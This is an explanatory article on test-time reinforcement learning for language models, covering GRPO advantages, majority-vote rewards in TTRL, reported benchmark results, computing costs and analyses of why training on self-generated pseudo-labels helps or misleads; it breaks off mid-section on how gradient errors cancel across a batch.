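# Test-time reinforcement learning for language models

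## What does it mean to train a language model while it is in use?

Test-time reinforcement learning is a family of methods that change a language model's weights while the model is in use, guided by reward signals that the system gathers during that use. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model responds. Normally a developer adjusts them during training and then freezes them, so a released model makes the same kinds of mistake after a year as it did on its first day. "Test time" is the machine-learning term for the period after the weights would normally be frozen. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the interest in these methods to the fact that deployed models keep meeting users, environments and problems that differ from their training data, and a frozen model cannot adjust to them.

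### One training step

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy and write it as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy for training, and a reward is the number assigned to that rollout, often 1 or 0. The reward may come from comparing the response with a known answer, from a program that runs the model's code, or from a reward model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a model trained on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected.

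Training tries to raise the average reward. The awkward part is that a reward carries very little information. A 0 on a two-page solution gives no hint about which line went wrong. Policy-gradient methods live with this by making whole responses more or less probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) traces the idea to REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992. With the refinement that Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe, one step on one rollout looks like this:

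θ ← θ + η · (R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The last factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction to move the weights to make response y more probable. R is the reward, and b, the baseline, is an estimate of the reward the policy would normally get on this prompt. The advantage is R − b. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero leaves the weights unchanged. The system averages the step over many rollouts because the step from any single rollout is mostly noise.

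The baseline removes much of the noise from training without changing its average direction. It also means that a success changes the policy more on a prompt it nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves.

### GRPO: scoring a response against its neighbours

Someone has to estimate that baseline. The older standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network for the purpose, typically about as large as the policy itself, and this costs a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The system samples a group of n rollouts for the same prompt, collects their rewards r₁ to rₙ, and gives rollout i the advantage

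Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage.

Some numbers help. Suppose that two of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two winners get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six losers about −0.58 each. If seven of the eight earn the reward, each winner gets only +0.38, while the lone loser gets −2.65. The rarer outcome in a group always gets the stronger push per rollout. And if all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Xu and Ding count this as a serious waste, because the system has paid for eight responses and learned nothing from them. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the bottom, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.)

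GRPO's calculation doesn't depend on whether the rewards are correct. If a wrong answer earns a higher reward, GRPO raises its probability just as efficiently as it would a right answer's. This hardly matters when the rewards come from a trustworthy answer key, but at test time there is often no answer key.

GRPO also has two brakes. One is clipping: the objective offers no further gain once a token's probability has moved beyond a set band around its old value. The other is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the updated policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀, which is usually the model as it stood before this training:

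D(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The value is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy assigns more probability to responses that were unlikely under the old one. A coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used the same measure to compare training runs. They found that a model drifted by 0.057 when trained for 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice as far when trained for as many steps on 512.

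Training a model while it is in use is risky, and it also takes more memory than answering alone, because computing the gradient requires keeping intermediate results that ordinary answering discards. Niu and colleagues report that a mid-sized image model used 832 megabytes to answer and 5,165 to answer and adapt. One way to save memory is to leave the main model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The common low-rank kind represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which holds almost 17 million numbers, two tables of width 16 hold about 131,000, or less than one per cent as many. An adapter cannot express every change that full training could, but an operator can store, swap or delete it without changing the main model.

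### Four things that are easy to confuse

When a model gets a hard integral wrong, the simplest remedy is to ask again. A system can sample 64 answers and return the most frequent one, or let a second model pick the best. This often helps, but it doesn't change the weights, so the same model answers the next question. Niu and colleagues call this approach test-time scaling, while Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call it test-time inference and use "scaling" for a wider category that includes training.

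A user might instead point out the mistake. The complaint becomes part of the prompt for the next attempt, and the model may well do better, but again the weights don't change and the correction is lost when the conversation ends. Some systems save such lessons in a memory that later prompts can draw on. Niu and colleagues' examples include MemoryBank, which keeps a searchable history across sessions, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which condenses experience into reusable strategies. They class this as test-time learning, which is reasonable because the model's behaviour changes and the change can last. However, the change is still only to the prompt, so an operator can restore the old behaviour by deleting the saved note.

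Test-time training changes the model's weights, but it doesn't have to involve a reward. One method in the same survey, TLM, trains the model to predict the next token in the prompts it receives. Another, Tent, adjusts a few parameters of an image classifier so that its predictions on new images become more confident. In both cases, the training objective is a mathematical function of the model's outputs, and a computer can directly calculate how each weight affects it.

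In reinforcement learning, the system samples complete responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards those with a positive advantage. In the integral example, the model would write 64 solutions, and the system would score them and update the weights before the model tried again. Sampling is useful when the score comes from a vote count, a compiler or a person's reply, because none of these provides a gradient.

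Another, less clear boundary separates training a model while it is in use from training its successor. Many developers could save conversations and use them to train their next model. Niu and colleagues exclude this because the improvement reaches only a later model, not the one in service. It is harder to say whether they would also exclude a system that retrained every night and went back into service each morning.

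### Three scales of updating

The methods differ greatly in how much experience goes into an update and in how many people then live with the result.

In the setting closest to ordinary training, the system has a fixed batch of questions without answers. It trains on the whole batch, usually many times over, and then answers the questions. The original TTRL experiments worked this way, although the name suggests a model that learns from every interaction. Zuo and colleagues ran GRPO separately on each benchmark, including AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition) and MATH-500 (500 problems). For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, which together determined the reward, and 32 of them were used in the update. Training ran on eight data-centre GPUs and lasted 10 episodes (in effect, passes through the questions) on MATH-500, 30 on the AMC competition problems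 and 80 on AIME. If each episode visited every question once, the model sampled 5,120 responses to each AIME question before the final evaluation. No user was waiting for a reply, and the paper mentions learning from a stream of incoming questions only as future work.

The word "online" is also used in two senses. Zuo and colleagues call their method online because each round of rollouts comes from the latest version of the policy, so the votes can improve as the model does. The same set-up is offline by Niu and colleagues' definition, because the test questions are all available at the start and the model goes over them repeatedly. Both uses are standard in their own fields. "Test-time" training in He and colleagues likewise uses the 40 problems of a target benchmark, while "train-time" training uses a general set of about 17,000. In much of this literature, then, "test-time" describes which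 questions the model trains on and does not imply that anyone is using the model during training.

A batch can also come from a single question. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a model write easier variants of one integral and trained it on them with GRPO and a numerical checker. The model then answered the original question, and they rolled its weights back before the next one, so nothing it had learned carried over.

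The second scale is one conversation. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the user's reaction to each answer into a reward of +1 or −1. After a failure, the method changes a small subset of the model's weights before the next attempt. Because the user is waiting, there is no time for thousands of rollouts.

At the largest scale, a service with many users keeps its updates, so one person's reaction can change the answers that strangers receive. This is much closer to what people usually mean by "learning from experience", but it is also where a bad update does the most damage. Niu and colleagues warn that weights carried over from one input to the next can drift or collapse, and that information specific to one user may leak into other contexts. Resetting the weights after each task avoids most of these problems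 but also erases everything useful the model has learned. A result from a fixed batch is weak evidence about a live service, because the batch experiment has a known set of questions, a definite end and a copy of the old weights to restore, and a service may lack the first two.

### Where the methods came from

The idea of training on test inputs came from computer vision. In 2019 Yu Sun and colleagues proposed test-time training for image classifiers that are given unfamiliar kinds of pictures. As Niu and colleagues describe it, the network has a shared body and two outputs, one for classification and one for a practice task, identifying which of four rotations an image shows. The practice task needs no human labels because the program rotates the image itself and so has the correct answer. When a new image arrives, the system trains the shared body on the practice task before classifying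 the image. This training helps classification only to the extent that the two tasks depend on the same features.

Language models provided another source of labels that requires no human annotators. In 2022 Jiaxin Huang and colleagues had a model answer each question several times, took the majority answer as correct, and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that had led to it. An answer treated as correct without being checked is called a pseudo-label. This kind of fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the selected text and makes no use of the responses that lost the vote. The majority answers also come from the model as it was before training, so Zuo and colleagues treat the starting model's majority-vote accuracy as the natural ceiling for the approach.

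Meanwhile, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards became the main way to train models to reason. The model is rewarded when its final answer matches the key or its code runs correctly. *OR Else* notes that DeepSeek-R1 applied GRPO's group comparison at larger scale, and He and colleagues also name Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series among the models that relied on such rewards. People have to write the answer keys for this training, and fewer people can do so as models take on harder problems.

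The methods of 2025 combined these approaches. In March, Simonds and Yoshiyama published their integral-solving method under the name "test-time reinforcement learning" (TTRL) and reported that it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on the MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam from 73% to 90%. The next month, Zuo and colleagues used the same name and abbreviation for a different method, which rewards a response for agreeing with the majority and uses no easier variants or checker. The second meaning became the usual one. For example, He and colleagues use TTRL for the majority-vote method and call the earlier one LADDER.

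## How can a model be rewarded when nobody supplies the right answer?

TTRL, as Zuo and colleagues defined it, rewards a model based on a vote among its own answers instead of a supplied correct answer. Developers already used such votes to choose which answer to return to a user, and Zuo and colleagues applied them to training, to decide which responses to make more likely.

### From 64 responses to one update

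One visit to a question has five steps:

1. The policy writes 64 responses. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, is 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and for models trained to reason at length, and 0.6 for the others.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
3. The program counts the answers, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label.
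4. Every response whose answer matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1. Every other response gets 0.
5. The system keeps 32 of the 64 responses, and GRPO computes their advantages and updates the weights.

On the next visit, the updated policy writes 64 new responses, and their vote may produce a different pseudo-label.

The "majority" answer in step 3 only needs more votes than any other single answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, started on the AIME 2024 problems, its most frequent answer accounted for 16.6% of its predictions, or about 11 votes in 64.

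Step 2 limits the method to tasks where a program can recognise when two answers are the same. This is manageable for numbers (1/2 and 0.5 should count as one answer) and multiple-choice letters, but not for essays. The program also ignores the reasoning, so a response that reaches the winning answer through two mistakes that cancel out earns the full reward.

Step 5 saves computation. A vote among 64 answers is steadier than a vote among 32, but computing a gradient for all 64 would double the work of the update. The rest of the training loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, so a developer can add TTRL to existing code by replacing the reward function. The choice of algorithm doesn't seem to matter much. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 with GRPO, PPO and PRIME (which also scores intermediate steps), the three learning curves nearly coincided.

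### When the most frequent answer is wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15 and the model writes eight responses, all of which the system keeps. Four end in 12, two in 15, one in 9 and one in 20. The pseudo-label is 12, so four rewards are 1 and four are 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO gives each response that ends in 12 an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each of the others (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

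| Final answer | Responses | TTRL reward | TTRL advantage | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

The update makes the wrong answer more probable and the right one less probable. It also treats the two correct responses the same as the 9 and the 20. Only the 9 and the 20 get the reward an answer key would have given them, and the other six rewards are wrong.

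A simplified policy shows how an update favours the most common answer. The policy chooses directly among the four answers, with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Each probability is proportional to e^s, where s is an adjustable score for that answer. One policy-gradient step changes each score by the learning rate η times the sum of that answer's advantages, divided by eight. The score changes by +0.5η for 12, −0.25η for 15 and −0.125η for each of the others. With η = 1, the probability of 12 rises from 50% to about 67%, and the probability of 15 falls from 25% to about 16%. A real update is far smaller, and it also changes the model's behaviour on other questions, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Considering only this question, though, the update makes 12 more likely to win the next vote too.

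This happens in real training runs. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reran TTRL on a set of questions, one of which asked for the smallest integer for which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, but a common mistake gives 3. After training, the model answered 3 in all 32 test responses to that question. Shen and colleagues chose this case because it was extreme, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

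### The original results

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark and tested it on the same questions. Their main measure is pass@1, the average accuracy of single responses, estimated from 16 responses per question. The table gives pass@1 in per cent before and after training. AMC is another American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

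| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 | 23.5 → 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 | 31.1 → 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 | 33.8 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 | 32.4 → 51.1 |
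| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 | 53.8 → 64.5 |

These are large gains for a method that never sees a correct answer. The best-known one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rise from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, appears in the paper's abstract as an improvement of about 211%, which sounds grander than 27 points because the starting score was so low. (The paper also claims an AIME improvement of at least 105% for all six models, but its own table gives Qwen3-8B 74%.)

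Results were weakest on GPQA-Diamond, where no model gained as many as five points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4. One plausible reason is that its questions have only four options, which makes it easy for many wrong responses to agree. Mistakes on AIME tend to scatter because an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

Zuo and colleagues also conclude that the method improves with model size, but the evidence is mixed. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters helped the mathematics models a great deal, but the 32-billion-parameter general model finished only 0.7 points above the 7-billion one on AIME and 2.6 points above it on average.

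A second set of models produced more uneven results. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct rose from 15.4 to 24.8 on AMC and from 40.8 to 51.0 on MATH-500, but fell from 0.8 to zero on AIME. With 30 questions and 16 responses each, 0.8% is about four correct responses out of 480, so the majority vote had almost no correct answers to select. Ministral-8B-Instruct rose only from 1.3 to 3.3 on AIME, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct from 1.9 to 2.5. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in long reasoning, rose from 51.7 to 69.2. Two more reasoning models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched on, gained about ten points each. TTRL can evidently still help a model after extensive training, although Zuo and colleagues tested the reasoning models with only four responses per question instead of 16.

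The NeurIPS slides of Zuo and colleagues give a different pair of AIME scores, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B rising from 16.7 to 43.3. These scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token and so gives one fixed response per question. On 30 questions, that is five correct before training and 13 after. Their code repository lists three further runs with greedy scores of 43.3, 43.3 and 46.7, or 13, 13 and 14 correct answers, so the result was not a single lucky run.

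TTRL can raise a model's average score over sampled responses without raising its score under greedy decoding. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average doubled after TTRL, while its greedy score stayed at 20.0.

Other researchers have since reproduced the broad pattern. *Hi-TTRL* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with half as many responses per question, 32 for the vote and 16 for the update. Average accuracy rose from 9.6 to 15.9 on AIME 2024, from 27.3 to 44.9 on AMC and from 34.3 to 71.4 on MATH-500, all close to the original figures. The measured gains are therefore real, but some of them may come from the model learning to finish and format its answers, which it often failed to do at the start.

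### Can the model beat its own vote?

The most frequent answer among n responses from a frozen model is usually more accurate than a single response. Researchers call the accuracy of the most frequent answer maj@n and the accuracy of a single response pass@1. If training only taught the model to always give its original most frequent answer, its pass@1 would equal its initial maj@n, which is the ceiling for older self-training methods.

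In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, TTRL exceeded this ceiling. On AMC, the final average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 points above the starting model's maj@16. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trained model's average accuracy over 64 responses beat the untrained model's majority vote over 64 on every benchmark they tried, and voting among the trained model's responses raised the score further. Some pseudo-labels must have changed from wrong to right during training, which is possible because the system takes a new vote each time it returns to a question.

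This isn't always true, however. Shen and colleagues applied TTRL to Qwen3-1.7B on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. The untrained model scored 46.1% with single responses and 67.5% with a 32-way vote. Training raised the single-response score to 56.1%, still well below the untrained model's vote. The trained model's 32-way vote scored 65.0%, one question fewer than the untrained model's. Someone who had these 40 problems to solve and could generate 32 responses to each would have gained nothing from the training.

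The contrast may be partly due to the starting models. Qwen3-1.7B began with far better single responses than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did on a similar set, so TTRL had less room to improve them.

### How close does it come to an answer key?

TTRL can also be compared with the same training on correct answers. Zuo and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the MATH-500 test questions with the true labels. They called it "RL (leakage)" because it gives the model the test answers, which a fair test would not allow. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the TTRL curve came close to the RL (leakage) curve. They took this as a sign that voting can replace labels with little loss.

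Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison on several models and got a much wider range of results. The figures below are pass@1 percentages, and the MATH-500 row uses 370 of the 500 questions.

| Model and questions | Untrained | TTRL | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, 600 hard MATH problems | 69.4 | 79.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 14.0 | 20.2 | 24.7 |
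| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 46.1 | 56.1 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC 2023 | 12.4 | 49.5 | 88.2 |

The original finding holds on MATH-500, where the gap is about one point, but on AMC with Llama the gap is almost 39 points. Rewards given to wrong answers explain much of the difference. They made up about 7% of the rewards of 1 in the MATH-500 run and 48% in the Llama run.

The true-label scores also need some caution. A model that trains for 120 updates on 40 questions with the correct answers can partly memorise those answers, so a score of 88.2 doesn't show that Llama could solve 88% of new AMC problems. Memorisation can also happen under TTRL, where it can preserve a wrong answer.

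Zuo and colleagues also compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with TTRL to Oat-Zero-7B, a similar model that other researchers trained on 8,900 labelled problems. Under greedy decoding, the TTRL model averaged 65.0 over AIME, AMC and MATH-500, while Oat-Zero-7B averaged 62.0. This is weak evidence for TTRL because only the TTRL model was trained on the unlabelled test questions. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the different set-ups make the comparison seem unfair.

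### Transfer, difficulty and failed runs

Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each benchmark, tested it on others, and found substantial gains throughout. Memorisation alone can't explain these gains, because learning the answers to one benchmark's questions wouldn't help on another. The results are weaker evidence of better mathematical reasoning, since a habit such as finishing within the length limit would help on all these benchmarks.

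The gain depends on how much the model can already do. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by its five official difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 on the easiest level, but only from 22.3 to 39.2 on the hardest. They attribute the difference to a lack of prior knowledge at the harder levels. TTRL supplies no new facts or worked solutions, so a model that almost never reaches a right answer has little to learn from, as with Mistral-Nemo on AIME.

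Zuo and colleagues show two runs on AIME 2024 that failed with unsuitable settings for temperature and batch size (the number of questions that contribute to one update). In both runs, the entropy of the model's output (a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) stayed high throughout, so the model never settled on a way of answering. For hard benchmarks, they recommend a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6 to increase exploration, and many more episodes when the question set is small.

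This advice is hard to apply. A developer with an answer key can try several settings and keep the one that scores best, but TTRL is meant for cases where there is no key. Zuo and colleagues suggest watching quantities that need no labels, such as entropy, the average reward and the winning answer's share of the vote. These can reveal a run that never settles, but they are much less useful for detecting one that settles on wrong answers, because the average reward and the vote share rise in that case too.

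### The computing bill

At one visit per question in each of the 80 episodes, training on the 30 AIME problems takes

30 × 80 × 64 = 153,600 responses.

A single 64-way vote over the same 30 questions takes 30 × 64 = 1,920 responses. TTRL needs 80 times as many, plus the computation for its updates. The ratio equals the number of episodes, so it falls to 10 on MATH-500, where training takes 320,000 responses and one vote takes 32,000.

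The number of responses is a fair approximation of training time because generating them tends to take most of that time. *TTRSD* (2026), a paper on a related method for models that read images, reports that generating the response took 96.5% of one training step for a model with two billion parameters. That measurement was for one response at a time. Training systems normally generate many in parallel, which is more efficient, so generation probably takes a smaller share of a full run.

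For small models, the expense is modest in absolute terms. Xu and colleagues' AIME run used 48.8 GPU-hours to gain 6.3 points, or about two questions out of 30. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), a paper on AI agents, reports that TTRL used 38 GPU-hours on a set of web-browsing tasks and 54 on a set of simulated household tasks. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $184 in total.

A fairer comparison would give TTRL and majority voting the same amount of computation. Zuo and colleagues compare TTRL with a vote among 64 responses, although the computation used for training on AIME could have generated 5,120 responses per question. The extra votes probably would not have helped much. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in a vote. One is chance, because a finite sample may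 not reflect the model's actual answer probabilities. The other is a model whose most probable answer is wrong, which nobody can generally detect without outside supervision.

Adding more votes makes the result more reliable only when the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 25% of the time, with the rest scattered. With 64 votes, the right answer beats that wrong answer about 70% of the time, and with 5,120 votes it almost always does. If the two percentages were swapped, the larger vote would almost always be wrong.

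The same compute could instead go to longer reasoning or a second model that checks the candidates, and both are harder to beat than a vote over more samples. The closest thing to an equal-compute test involves a different method. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model train an adapter on eight attempts at a question and then write a new solution. They report that this beat voting and other ways of combining the attempts, even at matched computation. But they chose questions on which at most three of the eight attempts were right, which put voting at a disadvantage, and they had prepared the adapter beforehand with solutions from much stronger models. TTRL doesn't use solutions from stronger models, so the result doesn't carry over to it.

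Giving TTRL more compute has mixed results. Shen and colleagues extended five of their runs. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 56.1 to 59.1 on AMC with nearly three times the GPU-hours, and from 20.2 to 23.8 on AIME with twice as many. Llama fell from 49.5 to 47.5 with more than double the GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues doubled the responses per question on AMC, to 64 for the vote and 32 for the update. Average accuracy rose by two points for one model and fell by 0.3 for another.

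Training on fewer questions may be the better idea. *SelectTTRL* (Li, Yue and Gao, 2026) used only 35% of the questions in each benchmark. It ranked them by how closely the model's internal activity during one initial response matched a pattern that tends to accompany correct answers, then left out both ends of the ranking. With Qwen3-8B, this gave 38.8 on AIME 2024, against 40.4 for training on every question, and 86.6 against 87.2 on MATH-500. The drop was larger on AIME 2025, from 23.5 to 19.8. A random 35% did just as well on MATH-500, with 86.7, but reached only 36.0 on AIME 2024. So for a large set of fairly easy questions, most of the training may be unnecessary, however the questions are chosen.

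Training can also reduce the total number of responses generated if the trained model stays in use. A 64-way vote takes 63 more responses per question than a single answer, so training that uses 153,600 responses breaks even after roughly 2,400 new questions, provided that single answers from the trained model are as accurate on those questions as votes from the old one. For a fixed set of 30 problems, training uses more responses than it saves, and the only reason to do it is a higher score.

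## Does the model learn something new, or grow surer of what it already believed?

A vote among a model's own answers adds no outside information about which answer is right. Yet TTRL raised some scores by tens of points, even on AIME, where most of the pseudo-labels were wrong at the start. Wrong labels may do less harm than expected, or training may mostly make the model's most common answers more likely. Some of the gain may also come from starting scores that understated the model's ability, or from test questions that were in its earlier training data. These explanations are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about how much each one contributes.

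### Correct rewards from a wrong label

Zuo and colleagues call their explanation the "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. When the pseudo-label is wrong, the only responses that get an incorrect reward are those that match it and those that are right.

Reward accuracy can therefore be much higher than label accuracy if the wrong answers are scattered. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. During training, label accuracy rarely went above 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a weaker model can get more accurate rewards, because it makes more mistakes and they agree less often.

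Suppose the correct answer is 204 and eight responses end in 12, 12, 35, 48, 70, 96, 113 and 150. The pseudo-label is 12, so the two responses that end in 12 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. An answer key would give all eight a 0, so six of the eight rewards, or 75%, are correct. But GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.73 for each response that ends in 12 and −0.58 for each of the others, so the update reinforces only a wrong answer. With the answer key, every advantage would be zero and this question would not change the weights, so the whole update is an error.

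The 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model's initial accuracy on AIME was 12.9%. A program that gave every response a 0 would be right about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. It matters more which responses get the 1s, and the lucky hit doesn't make those more accurate.

In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues similarly object that when answers are widely scattered, the consensus is weak and can reinforce wrong responses. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 64 responses to each MATH-500 question from Qwen2.5-3B and grouped the answers by how often they appeared. Rare answers were mostly wrong and very frequent ones were generally right, but those in between could easily be either. So TTRL is usually right to give rare answers a 0, but giving a 1 to the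 winning answer is much less justified when that answer has only a modest share of the vote, as is usual on AIME.

The lucky hit may explain why wrong labels do limited damage, but it doesn't explain where the improvement comes from.

### Sharpening

He and colleagues worked out what repeated voting does to a single question. They start from the usual objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

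π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Under majority voting, r is 1 for a response that ends in the winning answer and 0 for any other. The ideal update therefore multiplies the probability of every winning response by e^(1/β), leaves the others as they are, and rescales. If p is the winning answer's share of the probability before the update and p′ its share afterwards, then

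p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each ideal update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72, so a winning answer that starts with a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. If the correct answer is a different one that starts at 0.30, its share falls to 0.18, then 0.08, then 0.03.

He and colleagues call this sharpening. In their theorem, the winning answer's share approaches 1, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of about e^(−1/β) at each ideal update. In the limit, the model writes only responses that lead to the first vote's winner, in the same proportions relative to each other as before. This is the best argument that TTRL only makes a model surer, because the trained model writes no solution to that question that the original couldn't have written.

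The theorem has two stated assumptions. The answer that wins the first vote must win all the later ones, and every update must raise its share. He and colleagues report experiments that support both. The calculation also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy each time, so the brake moves along with the model. If the penalty stayed tied to the original model, the optimum in the example would remain at 0.64 however long training ran. (This protection depends on a large β. At the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and the optimum is practically 1 after a single update.)

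In practice, each round of training moves the model a small step towards the ideal policy, and then the model votes again. A share that rises at every step may still never reach 1, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed.

The assumption that the majority answer stays the same is the easiest to question. When two answers start nearly tied, chance in the first few votes can decide which one takes over. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example with eight responses per vote, in which the answer that started second won in 30% of runs. The assumption also conflicts with the original AMC result, in which TTRL beat the starting model's vote. A calculation that treats each question separately can't show how a vote moves from wrong to right.

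### Wrong labels that help on other questions

To see sharpening on individual problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes with eight rollouts per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens in the response, not a vote, so a response scored higher if its words were more predictable to the model.

The model's greedy answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just grew more confident in its original answer, whether or not it was correct.

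They then used the same reward on six problems for which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, again training on one at a time, and tested the model on two problems that it had not trained on. The model's answers to both went from wrong to right. These two problems had also become right in the first experiment, so He and colleagues already knew that greater confidence helped on them. The result shows that sharpening on one question can change the answer to another, but it is little evidence of how often that change is useful.

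Their third experiment is more informative, and it did use majority voting. From a general training set, they picked 32 problems on which the most frequent of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training used votes among eight responses, so one or two labels were right in a few early steps, but none were after step 100. The model converged on wrong answers to its training problems, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

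Training on 32 wrong answers probably reinforced something that right and wrong solutions share, such as working in steps, reaching an end and stating an answer in the expected form. It is unlikely to have taught the model new mathematics.

### How errors cancel within a batch

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this spillover more generally. Every question uses the same weights, and each update adds up the gradients (the directions in which to move the weights) from a whole batch of questions. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions caused the rest. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors from many questions push the weights in the same direction.

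A general rule for adding vectors makes this precise. For B vectors with typical length s and average alignment ρ,

‖v₁ + … + v_B‖² = B · s² · (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is roughly the average cosine between pairs of vectors. It is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. If ρ = 0, the length of the sum grows as √B, as in a random walk. If ρ is positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to B.

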